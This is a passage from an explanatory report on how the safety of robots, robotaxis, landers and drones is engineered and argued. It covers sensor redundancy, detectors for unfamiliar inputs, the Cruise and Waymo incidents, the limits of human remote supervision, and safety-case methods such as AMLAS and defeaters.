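These figures assume that the layers fail independently. If the first two use the same map of the surroundings, neither will account for a pedestrian missing from it, and only the backup can respond. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use the second AI system to make the backup's harsh interventions rare enough for passengers to accept, not as proof of safety. They compare eight arrangements and consider strong assurance possible only for the four that include a conventional backup, and only against hazards that the backup can detect and respond to.

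### What a second sensor adds

Engineers also protect against failures by installing two or more of the same part. If each of two sensors fails on 1 percent of trips and the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a loss of power. These shared failures occur on 0.1 percent of trips. Each sensor also fails independently on 0.9 percent of trips, so independent failures disable both on the same trip 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008 percent, of the time. In total, both sensors fail on about 0.11 percent of trips, eleven times the figure for independent sensors. The table extends the calculation to other cases, assuming that a shared cause disables every sensor.

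| Share of failures with a common cause | Two sensors, both fail | Three sensors, all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

When a tenth of the failures share a cause, adding a third sensor barely improves reliability, and removing shared causes helps much more. The last row describes Ariane 5's two identical guidance units.

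Different kinds of sensors share fewer causes of failure. Darkness, for example, affects a camera but not a radar. But a camera and a radar on the same car may still depend on the same power supply, computer or clock, or be affected by the same programmer's misunderstanding. Redundancy also works better against missing readings than against wrong ones, because a disagreement between sensors does not show which one is wrong.

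Separately trained networks have the same weakness as the separately written programs that Butler and Finelli considered. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that combining different perception systems usually improves reliability, but doubt that anyone can prove by how much, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. They ask whether any training data would have included a pedestrian thrown under a car's wheels, as happened to a woman in San Francisco in 2023.

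### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can assign 99 percent confidence to its label for a scene unlike anything in its training data, so engineers have built separate detectors for unfamiliar inputs. One common type uses the few hundred or few thousand numbers that the network's later layers produce to summarise each image. The detector measures how far the numbers for a new image lie from those for the training images and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Another type runs several separately trained networks and raises an alarm when their outputs disagree.

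Lowering a detector's alarm threshold catches more unfamiliar scenes but also produces more false alarms. At one check per second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent means 3.6 false alarms an hour. If a fleet the size of Starship's, with 2,700 robots, were all running with such a detector, people would face nearly 10,000 false alarms an hour. To get one false alarm per 100 hours on each robot, the rate would have to fall to 1 in 360,000 checks.

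If unfamiliar scenes are rare, most alarms from a detector that looks for them will be false. Suppose that a detector raises about 100 false alarms in 100,000 checks and catches 90 percent of unfamiliar scenes. If one check in 100,000 involves an unfamiliar scene, those checks will produce only 0.9 real alarms on average. Fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real, and even a real one may be triggered by something harmless, such as a new design of litter bin.

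Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the machine reacts. However, repeated alarms are not independent evidence of a problem, because a robot looking at the same odd litter bin will raise the same alarm each time. Waiting also uses up time the robot may need to stop. It is better to match the response to the consequences of a mistake. A robot can slow down for every alarm, which causes little disruption, and stop only if the alarm persists.

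Bloomfield and Rushby favour perception software that continually predicts what its sensors will measure next and treats a large error as a surprise. If a car that was in view suddenly disappears, the software can infer that another vehicle is hiding it and slow down. This uses information that a detector working on single images ignores. But the method fails if the system cannot recognise white trucks against clouds, because it will then predict no truck, detect no truck and register no surprise.

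A detector that flags unfamiliar scenes cannot catch every misreading, because a network can also misread an ordinary scene. The Tallinn robot's training data may have included many similar junctions.

### What a proof can establish

Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and colleagues have proved safety properties of systems that use learned perception to keep a car in its lane or land an aircraft. According to Nautilus, they first assume that the controller is safe when it has perfect perception, then work out how large the perception errors can become before the system is unsafe. This gives them a "perception contract", a range within which the network's output must stay.

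For example, a car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. Suppose engineers prove that the controller keeps the car within 0.3 metres of the software's estimate of the lane's centre. If that estimate is never wrong by more than 0.4 metres, the car is never more than 0.7 metres off centre and stays in its lane. The proof covers every curve and speed in the model, including combinations nobody tested, and does not depend on how the network works inside.

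The proof holds only if the network's position error stays within 0.4 metres, and the evidence for that is statistical. Engineers compare the network's estimates with the true positions on a sample of images and calculate how often the error stays within the limit. If it does so 99.9 percent of the time and the software makes ten estimates a second, one estimate will exceed the limit every 100 seconds on average. A single bad estimate may do no harm, but the proof no longer guarantees that it won't.

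Several assumptions about the sensors therefore have to hold:

- The camera must stay where the engineers mounted it and keep its calibration.
- Fog, rain and glare must stay within the range that the sample covered.
- The sample must resemble the roads on which the car will drive.

A distribution shift can break the last two without any visible fault. An assumed limit can also be wrong from the start, as it was for the Schiaparelli lander's rotation.

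When the Nautilus article appeared, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method as a way to land a drone on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aeroplane. Dragos Margineantu of Boeing said that working out the uncertainty in the estimates was one of the biggest challenges. The method suits lane keeping and runway alignment because engineers can measure the error in metres, but it is much harder to write a contract stating that nobody is about to step off the kerb.

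### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Most protective systems ultimately put the machine in a safe state, such as stopped at the side of the road. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car seriously injured a woman while pulling over to reach such a state.

Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two into a single timeline:

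| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan hits the woman in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at about 30 km/h and then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
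| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | The software detects that one wheel is turning differently from the others and starts to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about six metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour. It might have gone up to 30 metres if it had not detected from the wheel that something was wrong.

The braking before the impact supports the use of simple guards, because the software had largely lost track of the woman as a pedestrian and braked for an unidentified object ahead. Exponent calculated that braking could have prevented contact only if it had begun the moment she landed in the lane. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the stopping formula gives an impact at about 12 kilometres per hour instead of 30. Koopman adds that almost five seconds before the car hit her, it had data showing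 that she and the Nissan were on a collision course, but it did not account for a possible collision between them.

After the impact, the software had to choose between an emergency stop and pulling over to the outermost lane. It used an inaccurate position for the woman, wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, and chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong. According to Exponent, the misclassification was the root cause and the map error contributed. The car would probably have stayed still if either the classification or the map had been correct. Exponent found no hardware or software malfunction, so the failure was largely an interaction between the wrong position, the wrong map and a rule that made sense for other crashes.

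Koopman warns that Cruise commissioned the investigation while trying to regain regulators' trust, and that the published technical report is heavily redacted. But public authorities agree with the report's main point. The Department of Justice attributes the car's second movement to its failure to detect that a pedestrian was underneath. In its *Order of Suspension* (2023), the California DMV, which licenses driverless cars, found that pulling over increased the risk of further injury to the pedestrian and may have caused it.

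The California DMV said that Cruise showed it a video that ended at the first stop. Cruise's investigators concluded that staff had played or tried to play the full video, but that connection problems may have interrupted it and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. According to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, two written reports it received from Cruise also left out the dragging.

Engineers call the state the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman explains that the name is misleading, because the industry definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. He proposes that a car should not move after a collision until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. A stopped car can also be dangerous, for instance if it blocks a fire engine. Koopman suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis had encouraged Cruise to make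 its cars clear the road quickly. But remote staff connected within five seconds, so waiting for them would have blocked the street only briefly.

Cruise staff later called it an "insane hypothetical" that the software should have tracked the woman through such an impact. The exact sequence was unusual, but people do get trapped under cars in ordinary accidents, and rescue services train for it, so the danger was already known. Either Cruise's designers dismissed the possibility, or they never learned what rescuers know about it.

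### When there is nowhere to stop

Whether a state is safe depends on the machine and on the moment:

| Machine | Usual safe state | When it is unsafe or unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Pavement robot | Standing still | On a road crossing |
| Robotaxi | Standing at the roadside | With a person underneath, or in the way of an ambulance |
| Delivery drone | Hovering, or landing at once | With a nearly empty battery, or above a crowd |
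| Lunar lander before descent | Staying in orbit | When power or the time for a usable landing site runs out |
| Lunar lander late in descent | None | Always |

A lunar lander could in principle return to orbit, as the Apollo crews could have done by leaving the lower half of their craft behind. But regaining the necessary speed, about 1,700 metres per second, with a typical engine takes fuel equal to more than 40 percent of the lander's mass at that point, and robotic landers do not normally carry that much. Hovering takes less fuel, roughly 3 percent of the mass per minute, but it only postpones the landing. If the engine fails while the craft is hovering at 100 metres, the craft hits the ground 11 seconds later at 18 metres per second.

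A monitor on a lander can therefore only switch to another way of landing. HAKUTO-R Mission 1's filter did this when it rejected the altimeter and continued with inertial measurements alone, but the fallback was worse than what it replaced. Simplex requires engineers to show that the backup will work from the moment it takes over, but nobody could have shown that an inertial estimate would stay accurate for the rest of the descent over unfamiliar ground. Landings are the strongest case for Premise 4, that physical action often leaves no time for recovery or no safe state.

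A rocket cannot stop during launch, so its final safeguard protects the people below by destroying the rocket. Many rockets now carry an autonomous flight termination system, which compares the rocket's position and speed with limits set before launch. The system has to account for where the pieces would land as well as where the rocket is. Without air resistance, a rocket 30 kilometres up and moving horizontally at 500 metres per second would come down 39 kilometres further on. If the rocket breaks a limit, the system destroys it, usually by setting off explosive charges that open the fuel tanks.

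SpaceX's Starship needed its destruct system on its first full test flight, on 20 April 2023. According to a letter from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2023), the rocket left its expected path, the system issued the destruct command, and the rocket broke up after an "unexpected delay". The letter does not give the length of the delay, but Fortune (2023) reported that it was nearly a minute and attributed the figure to Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive.

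The software made the right decision, but the system was slow to carry it out. This delay corresponds to *t* in the braking formula. A rocket moving at 500 metres per second would cover 25 kilometres in 50 seconds, so limits that allow for only a second or two of delay would be far too close to populated areas. The FAA listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the termination system. According to SpaceNews, SpaceX said it had made the system more reliable.

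## What human supervisors can and cannot catch

Engineers often count on people to deal with failures that monitors and backups miss, because a person can reason about a situation that nobody anticipated. That works only if someone notices the problem in time and is free to deal with it. When the Cruise car ran over a woman in San Francisco in 2023, remote staff connected to it within five seconds, but the car had already begun to drag her.

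### Four kinds of supervisor

| Supervisor | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard operator | Sits in the machine and takes over the controls | Uber's test car in Tempe |
| Remote driver | Steers and brakes from a distance, using video | Bliq's taxis in Tallinn |
| Remote assistant | Answers questions or suggests a path while the software keeps driving | Waymo's robotaxis |
| Mission control team | Follows one craft's data and sends it commands | Lunar landers |

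Waymo's remote assistants do not watch its cars continuously, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). A car sends them a specific question, and its software can use or reject the answer. Tesla told the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 16 kilometres per hour, according to the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Some Waymo staff can also move a stopped car forward at about 3 kilometres per hour, but the company said they had done so only in training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

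An onboard operator or remote driver may notice a mistake that the software has not detected. An assistant who only responds to requests for help will usually miss it, because a robot that is 99 percent confident that a red light is green would not normally request help.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined the work left to people after engineers automate an industrial plant or a flight deck. Designers leave operators the tasks they could not automate. Operators must also watch for failures and take over when one occurs. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

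Manual skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has only watched a process for a long time may become inexperienced again. An inexperienced operator makes the process swing above and below a new target level instead of bringing it there with a few smooth actions. But when a person has to take over, something is probably wrong with the plant, so the job requires more skill than usual.

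The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over within seconds must act on very little information.

Watching for failures is no easier. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's finding that even highly motivated people start missing things after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, a recent study of controllers' fatigue, describes this decline as one of the most robust findings in attention research. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and better than people, nobody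 can check its decisions in real time.

Training helps less with unanticipated failures than with known ones, because engineers cannot program an unknown fault into a simulator. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

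Her argument applies less to remote assistants, who may answer questions all day rather than watch an uneventful screen. But most of their practice is with common questions, so it may not prepare them for a rare one.

### How quickly people react

In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026), Ficarella, Maille and colleagues had 12 volunteers supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. The display showed altitude, speed, heading and flap position, which all fluctuated slightly. At intervals of 8 to 92 seconds, the autopilot made a larger change that lasted three seconds, and the volunteers had to judge whether it went in the same direction as the previous one.

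The volunteers reacted more slowly after longer waits and gave no answer in about 10 percent of trials. The group was small, its members were aged 24 to 31, and the task was artificial. The waits were also much shorter than the hours or days that may pass between serious mistakes by a good driving system, so the experiment cannot show how slowly a real supervisor would react.

The time drivers need to take back control of an automated car also varies widely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover studies, found mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car covers 76 metres in the average time and 550 metres in the longest. These studies usually measure from the moment the car asks the driver to take over, so the figures leave out the time a driver needs to notice a failure that triggers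 no request. In Tempe, Uber's software warned its operator only about 0.2 seconds before the impact.

### Signal delay

Radio signals take about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, or 2.6 seconds for the round trip. A craft falling at a steady 42 metres per second drops about 109 metres during the round trip.

HAKUTO-R Mission 2 was 193 metres above the Moon's surface and descending at 42 metres per second when contact ended, according to Payload. A command sent the instant this reading reached Earth would have arrived when the lander was 84 metres up, two seconds before impact. Stopping in 84 metres would have taken a deceleration of 10.5 metres per second squared, more than twice what the lander needed at 193 metres. If the controller had taken two seconds to understand the reading and respond, the command would have arrived as the lander hit the ground.

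Mars is between about 55 and 400 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal takes from 6 to 45 minutes to travel there and back. A landing lasts about seven minutes. The craft has usually landed or crashed before controllers receive the signal that it has entered the atmosphere.

Mission control teams can do much more about problems that leave them time to respond. Intuitive Machines' engineers, for example, had three orbits to work on IM-2's noisy rangefinder before the lander's descent.

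On Earth, the communication delay is a fraction of a second. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Markey's office found averages from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds among the companies that gave figures, and a worst case of 500 milliseconds at May Mobility. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about four metres in 300 milliseconds. The delay hardly matters when a car has stopped to request remote assistance, and the wait for a free person usually matters more.

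### How many people a fleet needs

The average number of people busy helping vehicles is the number of requests per minute times the minutes each request takes. The table shows this average for 1,000 vehicles whose requests take two minutes each.

| Each vehicle asks once every | Requests per minute | People busy on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 minutes | 1 | 2 |
| 100 minutes | 10 | 20 |
| 5 minutes | 200 | 400 |

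A company needs some spare staff even on an ordinary day, because several requests sometimes arrive at once by chance. Twenty-five people could handle the requests in the middle row with an average wait of about five seconds, according to a standard queueing formula.

If something then made every vehicle need help every five minutes, those 25 people could still answer only 12.5 requests a minute. Each vehicle would get an answer once every 80 minutes. It would drive for three of those minutes, receive help for two and wait for the other 75. At any moment, about 940 of the 1,000 vehicles would be waiting.

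Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. If all the vehicles were on the road and each request took two minutes, the assistants could handle at most one request per vehicle every 86 minutes. The real limit is unknown because none of the seven companies that Markey's office questioned would say how often their staff intervene.

Better tools can help supervisors resolve each request faster. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people guided simulated cars through road works. They handled one to four cars at once and had two minutes to get them all through. They could choose a path the system offered, place points for the car to follow, or draw its path with a mouse. At the standard zoom, each car needed at least three inputs when they chose a path, seven when they placed points and ten when they drew. Participants preferred choosing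 a path, and they resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw one. They could handle several cars at once, but they performed worse. The simulation had no signal delay, and all the cars had the same problem, so real work could be harder.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation first. The company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

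According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests to human staff rose far above the usual number and answers slowed down, so some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the 829 cars that entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. In the other cases, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve the car. SFCTA also reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40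 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation.

The people who could have cleared the cars were hard to reach. The director of the city's emergency department told a hearing that the department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

The capacity formula can show how this could happen. If all 7,000 crossings had required a two-minute confirmation, spread evenly over 11 hours, the work would have kept about 21 people busy. If half of the confirmations had come in the hour before the suspension, they would have required about 117 people during that hour, well above the 70 assistants Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later. Waymo has not published the number or length of the requests, so the real peak may have been quite different. But a company that based its staffing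 on daily averages would not have expected a shortage.

Stopped cars can also make the queue longer. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, observed that photographs from that evening show some robotaxis blocking others. It suggested that assistants may struggle to clear such a jam if they treat each car separately. For example, they may answer a blocked car before the one in front of it.

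Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's failure in a large power cut looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The cars largely behaved as designed, so the failure was in the interaction between the fleet and the people supporting it. Waymo says the confirmation checks had worked well in smaller power cuts. That experience was misleading because, like the gas explosion experiments that used too little gas, it was on too small a scale to reveal the problem.

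Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a blacked-out region so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake or flood could trigger different kinds of requests and fill the queue again. Fewer checks also mean that cars cross more intersections without human confirmation. Whether that is more dangerous depends on how often assistants had caught mistakes, which Waymo has not disclosed.

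### When the person makes the mistake

A taxi operated by the company Bliq collided with a car at an intersection in Tallinn on 23 July 2026, three months before the delivery robot accident in the same city. A person about 15 kilometres away was driving the taxi remotely with a passenger on board. Nobody was hurt. bne IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* (2026) gives the police account, as reported by the broadcaster ERR. The remote driver stopped at a red light and then drove into the intersection as another vehicle came along the bus lane. Other traffic hid the taxi from that vehicle's driver. The account does not make clear whether the light was still red.

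Bliq said its systems had worked normally and blamed human error. Even if that is correct, the remote driver may have had a poor view. A remote driver sees only what the cameras show and cannot lean forward to look past a queue of traffic, as someone inside the car could. Estonian law holds the remote operator responsible as the driver, but it doesn't establish how to prevent another crash.

It is also unclear whether anyone else could have intervened. According to bne IntelliNews, regulators required a safety driver inside every remotely operated taxi. But Tech.eu's *Bliq.ai wins approval for fully driverless road operations in Estonia* (2026) had reported in May that Bliq could operate under remote supervision with nobody behind the wheel. If a safety driver was in the taxi, neither person prevented the crash.

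This was an ordinary traffic accident, so it is weak evidence about unanticipated failures. A clearer example of supervision introducing an error occurred in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out. Nobody was hurt, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

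The companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car could plausibly do so if an assistant suggested driving into a wall it can detect. It is less likely to recognize a dangerous answer to its own request for help, because it makes these requests when it does not have enough information to decide for itself.

### When a second opinion helps

Suppose a human remote assistant answers 99 percent of questions correctly, and the software is right 80 percent of the time when it reports low confidence and 99.9 percent of the time when it reports high confidence. If the assistant decides the low-confidence cases, the error rate in those cases falls from 20 percent to 1 percent. Having the assistant decide the high-confidence cases as well raises their error rate from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. Human advice therefore helps most when the software reliably flags its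 doubtful answers, which it does least reliably in unfamiliar scenes.

Designers can also require more agreement where a mistake would be worse. A car could stay stopped on one person's advice but pass a possible school bus only if two people agree. Both would watch the same video, though, so they might make the same mistake.

People are particularly useful after a crash, when the car has stopped and the next step requires judgement. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

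As the software improves, a fleet may become less prepared for a surge in requests for help. If each of 1,000 vehicles normally requests help once every 1,000 minutes instead of every 100, the company can manage with 2 people on duty instead of 20. But a blackout that makes every vehicle request help every five minutes still requires 400 people, which is now 200 times the normal number instead of 20 times. The people on duty will also have had less practice, as Bainbridge warned.

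## How developers argue that a system is safe enough

Test results, hazard analyses, monitors and remote staff all leave gaps, so a company that wants to put a robot on the street has to judge whether they are good enough together. A safety case is the document that sets out this judgement. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a body of evidence with a clear, defensible argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Standards and regulations in nuclear energy, air traffic control and medical devices already call for safety cases.

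### A safety case for one crossing

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and an argument explains why the evidence supports it. Here is an invented fragment for a delivery robot that crosses roads at traffic lights:

| Part | Content |
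|---|---|
| Top claim | The robot drives in front of an approaching vehicle on a red light less than once in 10 million crossings |
| Operating domain | Crossings with signals in one city, on roads with a 50 km/h limit, without snow or ice |
| Sub-claim 1 | The robot enters on red less than once in 10,000 crossings |
| Evidence for 1 | 30,000 recorded crossings without an entry on red |
| Sub-claim 2 | The robot's cameras miss an approaching vehicle less than once in 1,000 times |
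| Evidence for 2 | 3,000 staged approaches without a miss |
| Assumption | Conditions that make the robot misread the signal do not make it more likely to miss a vehicle |

Multiplying the two rates, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, gives 1 in 10 million. This cautiously assumes that a vehicle is always approaching. The testing bound gives 95 percent confidence in each sub-claim from its own set of tests, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90 percent.

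Nothing in the table supports the assumption. Suppose that all the staged approaches took place under cloud. Low sun makes signals hard to read and also dazzles the cameras that look for vehicles. If half of the entries on red happen in low sun, and the cameras then miss one vehicle in ten, the rate of dangerous entries is

(0.5/10,000 × 1/10) + (0.5/10,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1 in 200,000

That is 50 times the limit in the top claim. A fleet making 100,000 crossings a day would have a dangerous entry every two days instead of every 100 days. The test records would still be accurate, and the error would be in the step that combines them.

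### Recording reasons for doubt

A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim in a safety case might be false. Engineers often write one as an exception beginning with "unless". The fragment above needs the defeater "unless low sun affects both the signal reading and the detection of vehicles".

Defeaters can come from expert reviewers, incident reports, tests or software that looks for gaps in the argument. The team then has several ways to respond:

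- **Get more evidence.** If the cameras really miss one vehicle in ten, the first 30 staged approaches in low sun will probably include about three misses. The test is cheap once somebody has thought of the problem.
- **Change the design.** A radar does not depend on sunlight.
- **Restrict the operating domain.** The robot could refuse to cross when the sun is low behind the signal. In Tallinn in December, the sun never climbs more than about seven degrees above the horizon, so this could block many crossings on every clear day.
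- **Accept the remaining risk or dismiss the defeater,** and write down why.

In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and found that teams usually record defeaters inconsistently and with too little explanation. Some published defeaters amounted to little more than "unless it doesn't work". The researchers used the review and their own experience to draw up 16 criteria for a good record. For example, the record should state who raised the defeater, which assumptions it relies on, what risk remains after the response, and what event should reopen the question.

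The criteria were turned into a one-page form, which was filled in for a drone that has to avoid other aircraft. The drone combines radar, a camera and the position signals that aircraft broadcast. Its safety case treated these as backups for one another, but when the sensors disagreed, the drone switched back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore". The proposed fix was to stop the camera from pointing near the sun. This reduces glare but not radar clutter, which is also listed as a cause, and some of the aircraft cannot use the fix. The defeater, meaning the reason to doubt the safety case, therefore remains open on the form.

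Gohar and colleagues tried the form on two systems but did not test it with other users, so it is unknown whether the form leads to safer machines. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records minor doubts and leaves out serious ones. A team that resolves 19 minor doubts and ignores one serious one can report that it has resolved 95 percent.

### The York method for learned components

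A machine-learned component has no detailed specification to check it against, so researchers at the University of York developed a separate method for arguing that one is safe, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published the first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a system that brakes for pedestrians. According to that paper, the process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

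Paterson and colleagues work through the six stages for a network that detects stop signs:

1. **Scope.** Engineers work out what the whole car needs from the component. In the example, the network must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95 percent of video frames within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a sign that does not exist in less than 1 percent of frames.
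2. **Requirements.** They translate these needs into measures that suit machine learning. The network must score at least 0.90 on a standard measure of detection accuracy, and must keep that score in rain, fog, glare and darkness and when a sign is damaged or partly hidden.
3. **Data.** They check that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The example uses images from Germany for a car in the UK, so the team has to remove signs that do not exist on UK roads. It also has too few images of heavy rain and adds artificial ones.
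4. **Learning.** They train many candidate networks and record the reason for each design choice. From those that pass the internal tests, they select one with a good balance between missed signs and false ones.
5. **Verification.** They test the chosen network on images that the developers have never used, with extra weight on difficult cases such as a half-hidden sign in fog. Where possible, they also prove that small changes to an image cannot change the answer.
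6. **Deployment.** They repeat the tests on the car's own computer, which may store the network's numbers less precisely, and plan how to monitor the network in use.

AMLAS links every test to a danger on the road, so a reviewer can question each step. In the example, a reviewer could ask how engineers measure the 95 percent in the first requirement. If they average it over all frames, a network that detects 19 signs perfectly and never detects the twentieth will pass. The car would drive through one stop sign in 20, so the requirement has to apply to each sign separately.

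The conditions in the second stage cover only what engineers thought to list, as do a simulator's parameters. The example has six conditions with three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations. Each new condition with two levels doubles that number, so a team cannot add every condition it can think of.

Paterson and colleagues accept that complete coverage is unlikely in most real systems. They designed AMLAS mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples. They list as open questions how to choose precise safety measures, justify the data and keep the evidence valid during use. A team also has to combine AMLAS with an analysis of the whole vehicle, for example under ISO 21448.

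### A safety case for a car that takes instructions

A vision-language-action model adds a new danger, because a passenger can ask it to do something unsafe. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, a research model that drives from camera images and follows written instructions. The top claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use. Two of the sub-claims are that it rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones.

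Whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the situation. An instruction to overtake may be fine on an empty road but fatal in front of a lorry. Yu and colleagues therefore listed nine driving situations, such as changing lanes, turning round and reversing, and considered what safe and dangerous instructions would lead to in each.

The safety case covers SimLingo only in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a camera as its sensor, so it cannot support a claim about real roads. The researchers published only part of the argument for the two sub-claims about instructions, left real-world driving for later work, and acknowledged that their own judgement may have biased their choice of hazards. Claims that hold in simulation can fail on hardware. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot arm for catching space debris whose physical tests revealed limits that had not appeared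 in simulation.

Even in the simulator, later results cast doubt on the claims. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested SimLingo in CARLA, partly on new maps. In six cases, the instruction conflicted with safety or the law, for instance by telling the car to drive less than a second behind another. SimLingo never followed these instructions, but it did not drive safely in any of the six cases either. If a model drove safely in nine out of ten such cases, and the cases were independent, it would fail all six only once in a million tries. The six cases are not a random sample, so they cannot give a reliable failure rate, but they make a high success rate hard to believe.

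These results also show that the argument is incomplete. The sub-claim about dangerous instructions held in a narrow sense, because SimLingo did not obey them. But a car that ignores a dangerous instruction can still crash while doing something else, so the top claim needs another sub-claim about what the car does instead.

The evidence for the sub-claim about safe instructions was weaker. In tests by You et al., SimLingo fully and safely carried out the instruction in 30 of 384 runs. They also gave it pairs of opposite instructions in the same scene, such as turning left and going straight on, and it completed both in only 2 of 192 pairs. Testing pairs matters because a model that always turns left will appear to obey every instruction to turn left. You et al. do not discuss the safety case, but it should record results like these as defeaters.

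### The Nimrod that had a safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official inquiry. He later said in a speech, *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), that an exposed hot pipe had ignited leaking fuel.

The Nimrod's safety case missed this danger. The manufacturer BAE Systems wrote it with a team at the Ministry of Defence, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Those involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because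 it had flown successfully for 30 years. But fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had caused no alarm, Haddon-Cave said in a speech to the oil industry (UK Judiciary, *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference*).

Thirty years without a catastrophe is weaker evidence of a fleet's safety than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini derived a rule by which someone who knows only this record should give the fleet a 75 percent chance of ten more years without one. Even that figure assumes that the aircraft and their use stay the same, but the Nimrods were ageing and had been modified.

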